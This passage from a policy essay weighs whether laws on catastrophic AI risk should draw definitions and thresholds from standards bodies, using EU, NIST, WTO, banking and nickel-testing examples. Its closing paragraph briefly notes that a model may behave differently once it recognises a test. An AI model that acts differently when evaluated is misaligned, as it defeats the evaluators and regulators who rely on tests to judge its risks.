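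A jurisdiction may still want its own standard when an international one exists. ISO/IEC 42001 had been available since December 2023, but CEN and CENELEC still wrote a separate quality management standard for the AI Act because the EU wanted one that matched its own legal requirements. The EU would probably demand the same of a standard on systemic risk.

Trade law gives countries some reason to use international standards. A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. This requirement can even determine how a law defines a word. The EU once allowed only one species of fish to be sold as "sardines", although an international food standard also allowed related species under names such as "Pacific sardines". Peru, which sold one of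 those species, challenged the EU rule at the WTO and won in 2002.

However, the sardine case is a poor guide to AI models. The agreement covers goods, while companies mostly sell access to models as an online service, for which WTO rules on standards are weaker. The AI RMF would hardly count as an international standard either, because NIST belongs to one government. Since neither ISO nor IEC has a standard that defines systemic risk from AI models, a country that writes its own definition isn't departing from one.

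### Who may decide, and who is in the room

How much harm a society should accept is a political question, and voters can't remove the members of a standards committee. A defender of standards would reply that committees needn't decide it. According to the European Ombudsman, the EU has limited its product legislation to "essential" matters since 1985 and used standards for the technical detail. Gipiškis and colleagues noted that where a standard in an older industry does contain limits, the legislator has approved them.

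This is a good reply as long as everyone agrees on what counts as detail. A threshold of harm is an essential part of the law, even when it is a single number that could be mistaken for a technical setting. If a committee changed California's figure from 50 casualties to 500, developers could stop assessing many disasters that the legislature had meant to cover.

Companies also have a large presence on standards committees, partly because, unlike most charities and trade unions, they can pay staff to attend meetings for years. The European AI committee has recognised this problem and set up a task group on inclusiveness, whose work includes ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). However, only the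 national members can vote, so ANEC can only argue its case.

Companies influence legislatures as well as standards bodies. California narrowed a bill's definition of catastrophic risk to satisfy the bill's opponents, and anyone can read the successive versions and a committee's account of the concessions. But working drafts of a standard usually circulate only among the people writing it, so outsiders have more trouble finding out who asked for a change.

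### Paying to read the law

Standards organisations earn part of their income by selling documents. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, lists EN 18286 for sale as a PDF. If a law took its definition of "systemic risk" from a standard, a journalist or an engineer might have to pay to find out whether a danger qualified.

The EU Court of Justice ruled on this conflict in March 2024. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the European Commission for access to four harmonised standards, three on toys, including chemistry sets, and one on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the standards organisations' copyright, and a lower court upheld the refusal.

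The Court of Justice overturned that decision and found an overriding public interest in disclosure. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to learn what the law requires of them. The Court did not rule that the standards had no copyright, so the judgment gives people a right to see them but does not make them free to republish. About six months earlier, an American appeals court had allowed Public.Resource.Org to post standards that were part of US law, as long as it did so non-commercially.

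NIST mostly avoids the problem of people having to pay to read a standard that a law relies on, since the AI RMF is free to download. A legislature could require a private standard to be published free before a law refers to it. Standards organisations that now charge for their standards would then need another source of income, perhaps public funding, which might make them more dependent on governments.

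### A national agency's terms

NIST's work is free to read, but the US government can direct the agency. The administration has already told NIST to remove several subjects from the AI RMF, and the "Super Intelligence" order has renamed the field. The defence in Texas's law cites the Generative AI Profile by its full title, which includes "Artificial Intelligence". If NIST renamed the profile to match the order, a court would probably accept the new edition as the "most recent version", but the defence would depend on that interpretation or on the law's clause about other recognised frameworks.

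Taking a definition from NIST is a larger problem for foreign legislatures, because NIST is also meant to promote American dominance in standards, and voters in France or Brazil have no influence over the government that sets that aim.

A reference to a dated edition would protect a legislature from such changes, but the law's definition would no longer update automatically. An international body such as ISO is harder for one government to direct, but slower. No arrangement combines quick updates, independence from any single government and control by the legislature.

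The most practical objection is that standards bodies have no suitable definition for a law to refer to. Neither the AI RMF nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets a level at which a risk becomes catastrophic, so a law that referred to either would leave each developer to set that level.

Supporters can answer that this describes only the current standards. Standards for other products contain plenty of numbers, and a committee could certainly produce a threshold for AI. But the objection about political choice would then apply in full.

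### How finance chooses its systemic banks

Banking regulators use a standard with a threshold, and they divide the work among several bodies. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, designed a method for identifying banks whose failure would damage the world's financial system. The Financial Stability Board uses this method to publish a list of around 30 banks each year. Neither international body can make law, so national regulators apply stricter rules to the listed banks.

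The method scores banks in five equally weighted categories: size, interconnectedness, substitutability, complexity and cross-border activity. For each indicator, the committee divides a bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks and expresses the share in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

Suppose a bank has exposures of $3 trillion and the whole sample has $100 trillion. The bank's share is 3%, so it scores 300 for size. If it scores 200 for interconnectedness, 150 for substitutability, 250 for complexity and 100 for activity across borders, its overall score is (300 + 200 + 150 + 250 + 100) / 5 = 200. The threshold is 130, so the bank belongs on the list. It is in the lowest group and needs extra capital worth 1% of its assets, weighted by risk, while banks in higher groups need more.

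Supervisors can also use their judgement to add a bank that scores below 130. This partly addresses the warning in the 2009 report to the G20 that a fixed threshold would miss threats. Countries can go further than the common method. The US Federal Reserve, for example, calculates a second score with its own formula and applies whichever result requires more capital.

The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. As with the proposed hazard scale for AI, regulators don't have to guess the probability of a rare disaster.

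To copy this arrangement, regulators would first need comparable data. Supervisors can order banks to report the same figures for the same date, but AI developers rarely disclose even their training compute. Regulators would also need tests that give similar results in different laboratories, and someone would have to publish the list. The Financial Stability Board includes both the United States and China, but the international network that works on AI measurement doesn't include China. Each country would also need a regulator able to impose graded safeguards on listed models, as bank regulators do with capital requirements.

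Even with all this in place, the formula would suit only some risks. It would work fairly well for a model that thousands of businesses depend on, since regulators could count those businesses and ask how quickly they could switch to another model. It would work badly for weapons because it scores each bank relative to its rivals, so a bank's score falls if they grow while it stays the same size. A model that helps someone make a nerve agent does not become safer when ten competitors offer the same help, so its score for that danger would have to be absolute.

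### Standard measurements and legal limits

One of the four standards in the Public.Resource.Org case illustrates a better division of labour. EU law limits how much nickel products such as watches and earrings can release, because nickel causes allergies. For many of these products the limit is 0.5 micrograms per square centimetre per week, and a coated product must stay within it for at least two years of normal use. The legislation sets both figures, and the standard describes how a laboratory can imitate two years of wear in a much shorter time before measuring the nickel.

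Legislators could treat some AI risks as they treat blood alcohol, setting a limit in law and leaving the test to a standard. A law might forbid developers from releasing a model that raises novices' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task by more than 10 percentage points. The standard would specify who counts as a novice, which harmless task stands in for the dangerous one, how long people have to complete it and how many must take part. NIST's draft on uplift could be the basis for this standard. Several countries could then use the same test with different limits.

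A law can also take its vocabulary from a standards body. NIST's definition of an "SI control incident" is more precise than any language in the state laws on actions an AI system takes without being instructed to. A legislature could adopt the October 2026 wording and decide for itself which incidents companies must report, for example all of them or only those that injured someone.

However, the way a test measures risk can change what a legal limit allows. Suppose the law lets a model raise novices' success rate on the test by at most 10 percentage points. If the test gives novices an afternoon, the model raises their success rate from 5% to 11%, an increase of 6 points, and passes. If the test gives them two weeks, the model raises it from 20% to 34%, an increase of 14 points, and fails. A committee that changed the time allowed could therefore loosen or tighten the law without changing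 the limit.

A law should refer to a dated edition of the test and give a public authority the power to approve each new one. The EU already has a version of this, since the Commission reviews a standard before citing it. Approval should be quick, because a test for last year's models may be too easy or too hard for this year's. It should also be public, with an explanation of how the new edition changes the results for models already on the market. Legislators would then be much less likely to overlook a change in the test that in effect changes the legal limit.

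The law also needs a rule that works before the standard exists. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models could use the code of practice in the meantime, and their duties took effect on schedule in August 2025. The EU had no finished alternative to the standards for high-risk systems and had to postpone those rules. A law on catastrophic risk could require developers to use the best available test and explain their choice until officials approve a common test.

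This division fits weapons and cyberattacks best, because evaluators can test for them before a model's release. It works less well for loss of control, since a model may behave differently once it recognises a test. For lost jobs or a gradual decline in privacy, a standards body could at most define what to count after release. Legislators who want "systemic risk" to include those harms will have to describe them in words and accept that companies and courts will argue about their meaning.
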